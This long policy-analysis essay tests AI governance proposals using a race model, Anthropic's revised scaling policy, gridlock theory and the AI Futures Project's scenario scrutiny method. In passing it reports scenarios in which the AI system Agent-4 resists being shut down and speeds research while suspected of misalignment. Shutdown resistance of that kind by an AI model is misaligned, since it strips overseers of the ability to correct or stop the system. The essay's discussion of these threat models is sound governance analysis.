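Verifying that a company keeps an agreement may also reveal how far its models have progressed, and a rival that learns it is close behind may speed up. But secrecy makes trust, and so any agreement, harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues concede. An agreement should ideally let inspectors confirm a company's precautions without reporting its capabilities, though in practice the same tests may show both.

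A proposal can also change the rules of the race. Suppose both teams, at a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.4, have to keep their safety at 0.6 or above. With the runner-up at 0.6, the leader can win at 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues mention that coordination could move teams away from the equilibrium but do not work out such a case. Under their model, the leader's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.48, so both have a reason to sign. The runner-up also has a reason to cheat, since it could secretly drop just below 0.6, win, and collect almost 0.6. Without verification, the teams would probably adopt the agreement, but it would probably not be stable.

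At e = 1, even adoption fails. The runner-up gets nothing if the leader wins, however safely, so it gains nothing from an agreement that keeps it in second place. This may be the most useful result for anyone drafting a treaty between the United States and China. A government that regards second place as ruin will not give up its chance of first place for a lower risk of accidents. It would need a share in the outcome, or some reason to think it could survive losing.

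### What the model leaves out

The model shows the direction of each change's effect, and sometimes that two changes have opposing effects. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a real company's lead on the same scale as its precautions, and nobody knows the value of e in Beijing or San Francisco.

Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements that they left out. Teams could differ in how much they dislike one another, they could have only a rough idea of one another's capabilities, and the race could unfold over time instead of jumping straight to its equilibrium. Time may be the most important omission. A real leader with a year's lead can spend it on safety research that makes later precautions easier, and may publish the results so that its rivals become safer too. In the model, the difficulty of taking precautions is fixed.

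These baselines also leave out customers and governments. A company whose chatbot leaks medical records may lose business to a more careful one, so precautions can help a company compete. This is plausible for ordinary products, but less so for the disasters in most of these baselines, which happen without a smaller failure to warn customers first.

The model assumes that every team knows the odds of disaster, and of its simplifications, this one could most change the verdict on a proposal. A real developer that thinks the risk is tiny will skip precautions even when it has a comfortable lead and doesn't much mind losing. The baseline would look the same, with careless developers and no agreement, but evidence about the danger might do more good than a treaty. Better information about the risks of AI could make a real race safer, even though better information about rivals' capabilities can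 make the race in the model more dangerous. A proposal for "transparency" may supply either kind of information or both, and an analyst should find out which.

### A pledge to pause, with conditions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first safety policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis of the policy, published by the research organisation GovAI.

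Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, blaming a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

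Anthropic's new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons or AI. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them.

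Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation that the race model and most deadlocked baselines describe. In the model's terms, Anthropic has promised to use its lead for safety for as long as it has one. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new policy. Anthropic's first promise would apply to Magma, the company in his earlier nearcast, but probably not to OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, whose rivals are too close behind.

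Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe holds in some cases of the race model but not in others. With two teams, a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader promises complete safety and keeps its word, the runner-up no longer has to race and wins with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader gets nothing, but the chance of disaster falls to about 20 percent. If there is also a third team, 0.1 behind the runner-up, the two remaining teams race each other once the leader drops out. The winner then has a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

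So a lone pause does harm when the remaining competitors are close together. It also does harm when they are less careful than the one that stops, a case the model excludes by giving every team the same preferences. Anthropic's argument depends on at least one of these conditions holding for its rivals. The first is easy to believe, since several companies are at the frontier. The second is harder to judge from outside, because every company has an interest in thinking its competitors careless.

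The old commitment had conditions too. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened this exception. Anthropic might lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, though it would also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that the company would ever have paused. An analyst who took the headline pledge at face value would have written a baseline in which one leading company reliably stops at the threshold, and would have concluded that a licensing law added little.

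Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but now favor it. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They point out that a pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to solve the collective action problem. But the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures. Williams and Freund prefer a company to be honest about its constraints. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, be campaigning harder for it.

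Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the commitments that depend on competitors. If every leading developer made the same commitments, good practice might last once all of them had adopted it, because each would have promised to match the others. But each would first wait for strong evidence about the others, and most of that evidence would come from the companies themselves. Such conditional promises could help an agreement last without doing much to bring it about.

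### Why institutions do not step in

The race model does not include governments, which could impose the minimum standard that rival companies can't agree on. A deadlocked baseline therefore also needs an explanation of why governments don't impose one.

Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young, three scholars of international politics, looked for a general explanation in a 2013 book on the failure of global cooperation. openDemocracy's *Gridlock* is the authors' own summary. They argue that cooperation stalled partly because it had worked so well. Post-war institutions kept the peace between great powers and opened up trade, which tied countries closely together. These ties in turn created problems that the same institutions could not solve. The authors name four causes:

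- Growing multipolarity: more states now matter. In 1945 the United States could essentially write the rules of the world economy after some consultation with Britain and other allies. After the financial crisis of 2008, the established powers needed the whole G20.
- Institutional inertia: many institutions gave special privileges to the countries that were powerful when they were founded, as the UN Security Council did, and have no built-in way of adjusting when power shifts.
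- Harder problems: trade talks once dealt mainly with tariffs on manufactured goods. They now reach into labour standards, intellectual property and genetically modified food, on which countries disagree sharply.
- Fragmentation: overlapping organisations compete for money and authority, and countries lack one obvious place to reach agreement.

Hale, Held and Young were writing about trade, climate and security, and the causes of deadlock they identify do not all apply equally to AI. Multipolarity applies least. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, so a limit on the largest models needs far fewer countries to agree than a climate agreement does. That should make agreement on AI easier, but the two countries that must agree are also the main rivals.

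The other causes fit better. An AI agreement would intrude deeply on domestic affairs, since checking compliance might mean inspecting what companies and armies most want to keep secret. Chatham House lists the UN, the OECD, the EU, ASEAN, the G20 and the G77 among the bodies countries have used to seek shared approaches, and finds that none has made substantial progress on global AI governance. A world AI agency would add one more body. Anyone testing a proposal for one should ask which existing bodies would give up authority to it, and why its founding members would later share control with newcomers.

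Nick Bostrom, one of the race model's three authors, has described the wider setting in which such races happen. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), calls it the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features:

- States cannot watch their populations closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone condemns.
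- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of this condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

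One of Bostrom's examples closely resembles the race model. In 1942 a physicist on the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that careful calculations had instead shown a 1 percent chance, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would have feared that Germany was building a bomb and might not stop for a 1 percent risk, so they might have gone ahead with the test.

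Separating Bostrom's first two features is useful in a baseline test because a proposal may fix only one of them. A treaty between Washington and Beijing addresses the lack of coordination between states, but it does nothing about a small group that uses a freely downloadable model to make a pathogen. If the baseline disaster happens that way, the treaty will have little effect even if both governments comply with it. Bostrom thinks that closing the policing gap completely would take something like constant surveillance of everyone. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and stressed the downsides of relying too much on governance. If he is right, an analyst should count the harm that a powerful new institution might do as part of its effect.

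Wilkinson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home if it chooses, and at the time of writing it preferred to shield them from regulation. In their view, China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and other countries want access to American or Chinese AI more than they want strict rules.

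The companies also have far more money and expertise than the people who might regulate them. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Most regulators cannot run their own tests on the leading models and have to rely on what developers report. Governments that don't accept the same evidence of danger also cannot agree on when to act.

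These obstacles need different remedies. If engineers found a way to check the size of a training run without looking at the model, China's stated objection to inspections would be much weaker, but America would still be reluctant. More money for regulators would help them test models but would not make either government want a treaty. The more of these obstacles a baseline contains, the less likely a single proposal is to overcome them all.

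### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, and that an AI crisis could make this happen. Their examples include a financial market freezing because AI systems fail one after another, and an autonomous weapon attacking when it should not. In such a crisis, leaders have less time to decide, opponents find it harder to block action, and coordination looks like the solution.

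They point to several precedents. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day, using a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Governments strengthened their cyber authorities afterwards.

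Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises don't guarantee cooperation. The response to COVID-19, for example, was disjointed. They think the result depends on how people understand the event, whether someone has the recognised authority to act, whether suitable institutions already exist, and whether the main actors' interests align for long enough. After Chernobyl, governments could negotiate at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed. In 2008, every major economy had failing banks at the same time, but a crisis that hurt only one of the AI powers would lack that symmetry. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing treaty texts and agreed limits in advance, so that governments can sign them while the crisis still feels urgent.

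The argument is plausible, but a few cases cannot establish it, since reform followed in three of the four precedents. The 2008 crisis also did harm beyond the new banking rules it produced. In *Breaking the Cycle of Gridlock* (2018), Hale and Held return to their earlier theory and argue that the crisis deepened inequality and resentment, helped nationalist and populist movements, and so made later cooperation harder.

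The race model helps to explain why a crisis could go either way. Enmity, e, is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured against one's own success. Suppose a government values its own success at 100 points, a rival's at 60 and a disaster at 0. It would lose 40 points if the rival won and 100 in a disaster, so e is 0.4, and with a lead of 0.2 the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Then a serious accident persuades everyone that a disaster would be much worse than they had thought, at −100 points. The government would still lose 40 points if the rival won, but it would now lose 200 in a disaster, so e falls to 0.2 and the leader can choose complete safety.

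Now suppose the crisis is an attack in which one country uses AI to disable another's defences. Governments may again conclude that an AI disaster would be worth −100. But they may also conclude that a rival's success would be far worse than they had assumed, at 0 points instead of 60. They would then lose 100 points out of 200, which makes e 0.5 and raises the chance of disaster to 60 percent. An analyst who adds a crisis to her baseline should therefore say what kind of crisis it is and what each government learns from it. "A crisis makes agreement possible" is too vague to test a proposal against. (Wilkinson and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, before the AI incidents and the US–China summit later that year, which may have shifted some of these positions.)

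The strongest reply to the crisis argument is that rivals have reached agreements without a catastrophe to force them. One example is climate policy, where the two leading rivals are also the United States and China. In 2013, Hale, Held and Young treated it as perhaps the clearest example of gridlock. After two decades of negotiations, a global deal had so far proved impossible, and they expected gridlock to deepen. An analyst writing a baseline from that evidence would have included no climate agreement. Two years later, governments adopted the Paris Agreement, although no single disaster had forced the United States and China to act. Hale and Held attribute the agreement to shifting interests in the two countries, which allowed the climate regime to change.

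They conclude from cases like this that a great power, or a large enough group of them, can break a deadlock when it has a strong interest in solving the problem and no other great power opposes it. Interests can shift for ordinary reasons, such as a cheaper technology or a change of government, and a baseline that holds them constant will miss these shifts.

The Paris Agreement is a limited precedent for AI. Each country chose its own target, so no government had to accept a ceiling written by a rival. Nobody expected that the first country to cut its emissions would gain a decisive advantage over the rest, or that the last would be at its mercy. The agreement has also been unstable, and Chatham House counts climate accords among the commitments the United States has since withdrawn from.

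The United States, Russia, China and three European powers negotiated a nuclear settlement with Iran, which is a closer parallel to AI because it concerned a dangerous technology. But the great powers were agreeing on limits for another country, and Hale and Held call their coalition fragile. They think such interventions tend to be too narrow, improvised and reversible to offer a lasting way out of deadlock. On this evidence, rivals can adopt an agreement without a catastrophe. Neither case shows whether they would accept and keep to one that limits their own most valuable technology, which is a much harder question.

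## Writing the scenario in which the proposal works

Once analysts have a baseline, they can add a proposal to it and try to write a scenario in which the proposal succeeds. This method is called scenario scrutiny, after the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025). The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, argues that many proposals for managing very powerful AI prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. It adds that the exercise can improve a proposal by exposing its weaknesses.

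Scenario scrutiny is narrower than scenario planning, a term that the 2024 essay *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* uses for methods that evaluate strategies across several plausible futures. In scenario scrutiny, the analyst tries to write one coherent story about a single proposal.

### Asking what happens next

The analyst starts from the business-as-usual scenario, adds the policy at the date when it would take effect, and rewrites everything after that date. At each step she asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor could gain by acting differently.

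A hypothetical American law requires companies to get a licence before any training run above a certain size. If an analyst adds this law to *AI 2027* at the start of 2026, OpenBrain has a reason to keep its runs just under the limit and put more effort into better algorithms. The analyst then has to decide whether the regulator can lower the limit, and how fast. The regulator also needs staff who can judge a frontier model, and OpenBrain wants to hire the same people.

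By the autumn of 2027 the leading Chinese company, which needs no American licence, is two months behind. OpenBrain's executives tell the White House that every month of waiting helps China, and a president who wants to stay ahead has a reason to grant a waiver. If the analyst writes that he refuses, she has to give him a reason. Otherwise she has to add something to the proposal, such as a matching limit in China, or accept that the law lasts less than two years.

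Ordinary policies have similar gaps. Even a well-designed policy rests on assumptions about who will staff it, who will pay for it and whether the responsible institutions have ever worked together, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *At Summer Camp We Stress Tested Policy Assumptions* (2026). People usually don't check these assumptions until the programme is struggling.

### Six weaknesses

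The AI Futures Project describes six kinds of weakness that the exercise can expose. It warns that its examples are oversimplified, and some are easier to repair than others.

Some proposals are "applause lights", appeals to values that nobody objects to. Suppose someone calls for democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence. To write a scenario in which this works, she must decide which countries vote, who owns the chips, and whether a majority can stop a training run that Washington wants. If she can't answer these questions, she has not yet proposed anything. The project does not regard all calls for multinational development as empty. CFG's multilateral agreement, for example, names the main parties and specifies what they would restrict.

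Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Governments might expect retraining programmes to work because displaced workers moved into new kinds of jobs after earlier waves of automation. But if AI can do all office work, people would have to move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human. The analyst has to ask whether there are enough of these jobs, how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do the manual ones, and what the companies renting out AI labour would gain from leaving any work to people. The project concludes that retraining is a bad proposal, because AI could also do the jobs that people retrain for.

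That conclusion depends on how capable AI becomes and how firms use it. In the British scenario Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, so retraining might work quite well. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's economic impacts before they arrive* (2026) announced a workshop at which unions, companies and civil society groups would consider a slow and a fast scenario for 2030, and work back to what they would need to start doing in 2026.

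A third weakness is a goal whose consequences nobody has worked out. The project's example is "beat China" in the race to AGI. It quotes the writer Gwern, who supposes that America wins, China's leader declares a national emergency, and China catches up a year later. America could spend that year hacking Chinese AI projects, asking the United Nations to ban rival systems, or selling China a licence. It could also do nothing and enjoy rapid economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Unless the proposer says what America would do with its lead, she can't say what winning would achieve. She might propose using the lead to make the system safe before releasing it, as Magma, the company in Karnofsky's nearcast, would do. The analyst then has to ask whether a company or government that has raced to get ahead would do that.

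### Actors who ignore their incentives

A proposer may also assume, without giving a reason, that some important actor will ignore its incentives. In the AI Futures Project's example, someone proposes an international agreement on AI safety and forgets that the countries that sign it would otherwise be racing, so they are probably looking for ways out. The equilibrium question is meant to catch this. The analyst can also vary the story with "what if" questions. What if it is much harder than expected to make AI systems safe, or the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator? What if progress is slow enough for China to build its own supply chain for chips? (Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had already used scenarios in a similar way to look for flaws in AI legislation.)

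A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the equilibrium question is useless when leaders like Donald Trump act out of ego or whim, and gave tariffs and incoherent export controls as examples. Later events give this objection some support. According to *AI #173*, by the blogger thezvi, the White House used export controls to shut down two new Anthropic models in June 2026, citing a technique for getting around one model's safeguards. An analyst who knew that Washington wanted to shield its AI companies from regulation probably would not have included this in a scenario.

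The project replied that it uses the question as a sanity check and doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium. If a plan works only when at least one major actor behaves very differently from what its incentives suggest, that counts against the plan but doesn't necessarily rule it out. The proposer can still argue that a president will probably behave irrationally in the way the plan requires, as long as she states the argument openly.

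This is a reasonable defence, but it works better for judging whether a government would eventually sign an agreement than whether the agreement would last. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American moves on frontier AI in 2026 as "mad executive scrambles" that officials often half-reverse, yet he thinks their direction is constant, towards more control of information and more concentrated power. If he is right, incentives are a better guide to the direction of policy than to any single decision, and one erratic decision can end an agreement that both sides had good reasons to keep. An analyst could rewrite the story with a leader who walks out in anger, and see whether the other parties would carry on.

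Another reader complained that every scenario makes unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can override them and who will comply without enforcement. In the licensing story, for example, much depends on whether the president has the legal power to grant a waiver. This reader argued that if nobody has legitimate authority to order or enforce a pause, the story is fiction however detailed it is. An analyst can guard against this by naming the person or body that takes each decision in the story and the power they use.

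### A treaty without inspectors' tools

The project's members found one of its six weaknesses, an inconsistency, in their own work. While planning their next scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI better than the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not yet exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop this technology, and named it after Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The exercise also changed what they thought governments should do now.

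This is probably the best evidence for the method, because the flaw was hard to see in an abstract plan. "Agree a pause" and "verify compliance" look compatible on a list until dates show that the pause comes before the means of checking it. Verification experts had reached a similar conclusion by another route. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argued that near-term research and state policy could make later agreements more likely by reducing the costs and security concerns of checking them.

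The tools are still some way from ready. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds them, describes its main system as a pilot. The system monitors network traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the computation to check what the chips were doing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that getting such technology ready would take one to two years, though its author has recommended grants to groups developing it and may therefore be optimistic. Even if the estimate is right, a government that started work only when a crisis made a treaty possible might have no inspection tools while leaders were still willing to sign.

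### Liability in a late-stage race

A proposal can also be sound in itself but miss the main problem. The project illustrates this by adding a law that makes AI developers liable for the harm they cause to *AI 2027*, at the point late in the scenario where the story splits. OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4, the suspect system that speeds up its research fiftyfold, or shut it down and lose its lead to DeepCent, the Chinese company. Liability does not help with either danger. It deters a company because a court may later make it pay, but the danger here is that neither the courts nor the company will exist by then. The project accepts that the law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier on.

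By the project's own method, though, those earlier effects need more attention. If Congress passed the law in 2026, the analyst should trace its effects from that year, because the law is weakest at the moment of crisis. Insurers might demand tests before covering OpenBrain, and those tests might reveal the problem in one of Agent-4's predecessors. This may be unlikely, since OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only inside the company, where no customer can sue.

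Someone who worries mainly about criminals and terrorists misusing AI could defend liability more directly. The courts would survive most such attacks, and the threat of damages might make companies more careful about who uses their models. This defense is compatible with the project, since one stated purpose of the exercise is to let people argue about which future is more plausible. The project's criticism is of people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still recommend liability as though it addressed those problems.

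### Testing modest policies

Supporters of liability can also reply that they never meant it to solve the whole problem. The AI Futures Project agrees that its method suits grand plans best, but it suggests a test for modest policies too. The analyst inserts the policy into her main scenario. If the outcome doesn't change, she looks for a scenario in which the policy would matter and asks how likely that scenario is and, in the project's words, how much she had to "contort the mainline scenario into a pretzel" before the policy made a difference.

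For liability to decide the outcome in late 2027, the writer would have to slow DeepCent enough that OpenBrain could stop without losing the race, make the likely harm small enough that OpenBrain would still exist to be sued, and make OpenBrain's executives fear paying damages more than losing to DeepCent. Each change is possible, but together they would produce a different scenario.

A law protecting employees who report dangers requires much smaller changes to the scenario. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027*, someone leaks an internal memo about the AI system Agent-4 to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the president orders tests of the system and then has it shut down. The analyst only has to suppose that the leaker would have stayed silent without legal protection. In the story as written, the leak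 happens anyway, so the law improves only the versions in which it otherwise wouldn't. But the law would cost little, and *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, lists it beside mandatory incident reporting as a measure that might win large majorities in Congress, with support from both parties.

There is no agreed scale for how much a scenario has been changed, and two analysts could count the changes differently. They can still compare two policies within the same scenario, as here, and judge which one needs the less likely set of changes.

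### Changing one assumption at a time

An analyst who changes a scenario should know which change produced the new result. In the competing-AIs scenario, the AI Futures Project treated two changes as its independent variables. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when people decide to shut it down. (Kokotajlo admits in a comment on the scenario that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.) The project kept the dates the same, because changing too many variables at once would "muddy the analysis".

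The scenario makes two main changes to *AI 2027*, so a reader can't tell which of them produced a given difference without also seeing a story with close rivals and a docile Agent-4, and another with a single leader and a defiant Agent-4. The scenario also differs in smaller ways. AI systems are slightly easier to make safe, the American government reacts more competently, and AI systems are more persuasive. One of OpenBrain's rivals succeeds in building a trustworthy AI, and the scenario's author says this is partly because he is more optimistic about the technical problem than his colleagues. A reader who concluded that competition between companies makes AI safer would be attributing to competition a result that comes partly from his optimism.

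However, strictly changing one thing at a time takes a lot of writing. Four yes-or-no assumptions already make 16 stories, and this one is about 6,000 words long. A sensible compromise is to write the main story in full and each variation in a page. According to the project, even a one-page scenario is better than nothing.

### An illustrative calculation

The licensing and treaty stories both require several things to go right in succession. The rough calculation below illustrates how much that matters, using invented numbers for the three questions of adoption, stability and effect.

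Suppose a treaty has a 0.1 probability of being adopted by governments, a 0.5 probability of lasting long enough to matter if adopted, and a 0.6 probability of improving the outcome if it lasts. Then it improves the outcome in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3 percent, of futures. The table shows how this result changes if the treaty's supporters change these numbers.

| Change to the proposal | Adoption | Stability | Effect | Futures improved |
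|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3% |
| Adoption rises by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Stability rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6% |
| Effect rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.5% |
| Stricter inspections | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4% |
| Weaker text | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Less intrusive verification tools | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 6.3% |

Adding 0.1 to the chance of adoption doubles the total, while adding 0.1 to either of the other factors barely changes it. Even a treaty certain to last and work would improve only 10 percent of futures if its chance of adoption stayed at 0.1. So supporters of this treaty should spend most of their effort on getting governments to sign, unless the same effort would raise stability by several times as much as it would raise adoption.

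The factors also affect one another. In this example, stricter inspections make the treaty more stable, but they reduce its chance of adoption by enough to outweigh that gain. Weakening the text can make adoption more likely, but the treaty may then achieve less. Wiblin describes this problem in Congress, where overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He fears that an AI bill watered down enough to win that many votes would not be especially useful.

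Less intrusive verification tools increase both adoption and stability, which is a good reason to develop them before negotiations begin. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes speeding up their development.

A low overall chance of adoption can also include a much higher chance under particular conditions. The 0.1 might combine a 20 percent chance of a serious AI crisis, in which governments would adopt the treaty with probability 0.4, and an 80 percent chance of no crisis, in which the probability is 0.025. If supporters prepared a text in advance, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, and this raised the probability in a crisis from 0.4 to 0.6, the overall probability would rise to 0.14 and the share of futures improved to 4.2 percent. An analyst who starts her scenario with a crisis should remember that it covers only 20 percent of futures.

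The 3 percent figure also leaves out the harm a failed treaty could do. In 5 percent of futures in this example, governments adopt the treaty and it then collapses, which is more often than it succeeds. If the parties had spent the years of the treaty building data centres that they could suddenly switch to AI research, the collapse might leave the world worse off than if nobody had signed. The analyst should therefore also write a scenario in which the treaty collapses.

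### Why a good story is not enough

A detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is. People judge an event more likely if they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project considers anchoring too much on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing it. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes anchoring as sticking to an initial estimate without re-evaluating it, and notes that it is more likely when planners rely on a single scenario. A story in which a treaty works can make readers forget that it may show one of the 3 percent.

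A recent European example shows how this might affect policy. *Europe 2031* is a five-year scenario by investors, AI researchers and security specialists in which Europe fails to secure its position in AI and becomes poor and irrelevant. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, shares its sense of urgency. But she objects that it depends on a long chain of assumptions and leaves out the harm of acting on them if they are false, such as billions in wasted spending and a deeper dependence on American cloud companies. She reports that within weeks the discussion among officials and experts moved towards getting access to the best American models, whatever the consequences. This is one participant's impression, but it suggests that an analyst should write a second scenario in which governments adopt the proposal and the danger never arrives.

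Details can also turn readers away. *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026) proposes that readers can reasonably treat a whole AI scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly absurd. This is fair when the recommendation depends on that premise, but not when the detail is there only because a story needs a date or a company needs a name. The AI Futures Project says that many of the dynamics in its competing-AIs story would be much the same in 2030 or 2035, so rejecting the 2027 date is not enough to refute the story. The project recommends using footnotes and supplements to separate confident claims from guesses, and adding a short list of the main ideas for busy policymakers, who may not read the footnotes.

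The project regards a plausible success story as a minimum requirement for a proposal, though not a sufficient one. It compares this to a city that requires every bidder on a construction contract to submit a blueprint and cost estimates. The blueprint lets the city reject unrealistic plans, but it still has to compare the rest. Likewise, a proposal with a plausible success story may have bad side effects in other futures, or cost more than a rival that does the same job.

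It is less clear that a success story should be necessary. The competing-AIs scenario ends similarly to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, after its author tried two other endings and ran into problems with both. He could not tell whether this reflected the world or his own lack of imagination. The same doubt applies to any proposal for which an analyst fails to write a convincing story. The Paris Agreement would probably have failed such a test in 2013. One failed attempt should therefore lower an analyst's confidence in a proposal without ruling it out. Confidence should fall further if several people with different views have tried and failed.

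Few people try to write a scenario in which a proposal works. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China agreement, suggests this is because testing your own proposal may expose embarrassing problems, while testing a rival's is a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. Larsen, who co-wrote that plan, says in *Plan A* (2026) that nobody has publicly worked through competing plans, such as an indefinite halt or a single international AI project, in nearly as much depth. Until someone does, readers will find more faults in *AI 2040* than in its rivals, partly because more of it is written down.

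## A full test: the AI 2040 plan for a US-China agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed test of a transformative option so far. On its default path, companies fully automate AI research in 2030 and soon reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China instead sign an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this, at its most basic, an arms control deal, which is an old and simple idea. The detail is new, and it fills a year-by-year story and more than a dozen supplements.

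In a late July podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo set out four principles behind the agreement. Governments would forbid the runaway process in which AI systems do the research that improves them. Developers would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, while customers' conversations would stay private. Companies in several countries would catch up with the leaders. If the agreement broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres they had built under it.

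### A government that is wise by assumption

The scenario assumes that the US government makes good choices. Everyone else follows their own interests, and other countries try to thwart America when they would benefit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the team worked by this rule. The AI Futures Project therefore calls the plan's adoption a recommendation and its effects a prediction.

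In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, but it does not change the race. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over whether to race China or make a deal. The unnamed winner goes on to negotiate the deal.

A columnist in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed for the sake of humanity. Kokotajlo answered that he had aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped that more savvy people would turn it into something compelling. The comparison is fair to the American half of the story but less so to the Chinese half, where the team had to find selfish reasons for everything Beijing does.

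Friedman makes the objection more precisely in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that anyone using a scenario to stress-test a policy can't simply stipulate the political transformation the policy needs.

An analyst has to assume the agreement exists to study whether China would cheat, or whether the danger would recede if nobody cheated. But she can't then cite the scenario as evidence that Washington would sign. The scenario also assumes that the agreement survives the American elections of 2032 and 2036, and that each president is as wise as the last.

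### Why China might sign and America might not

The team argues that China would have two reasons to agree. China's leaders would share many of the Americans' fears, since AI would be disrupting society quickly and they could not rule out catastrophe. They would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead.

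The race model shows why the second reason is strong, and why it doesn't apply to Washington. With enmity (e) at 0.4 and a lead of 0.2, racing is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.3 to the runner-up. Suppose an agreement makes both completely safe and gives each an even chance of coming first. Winning is worth 1 and a safe second place is worth 0.6, so each expects 0.8. That is more than either expects from racing, so both should sign.

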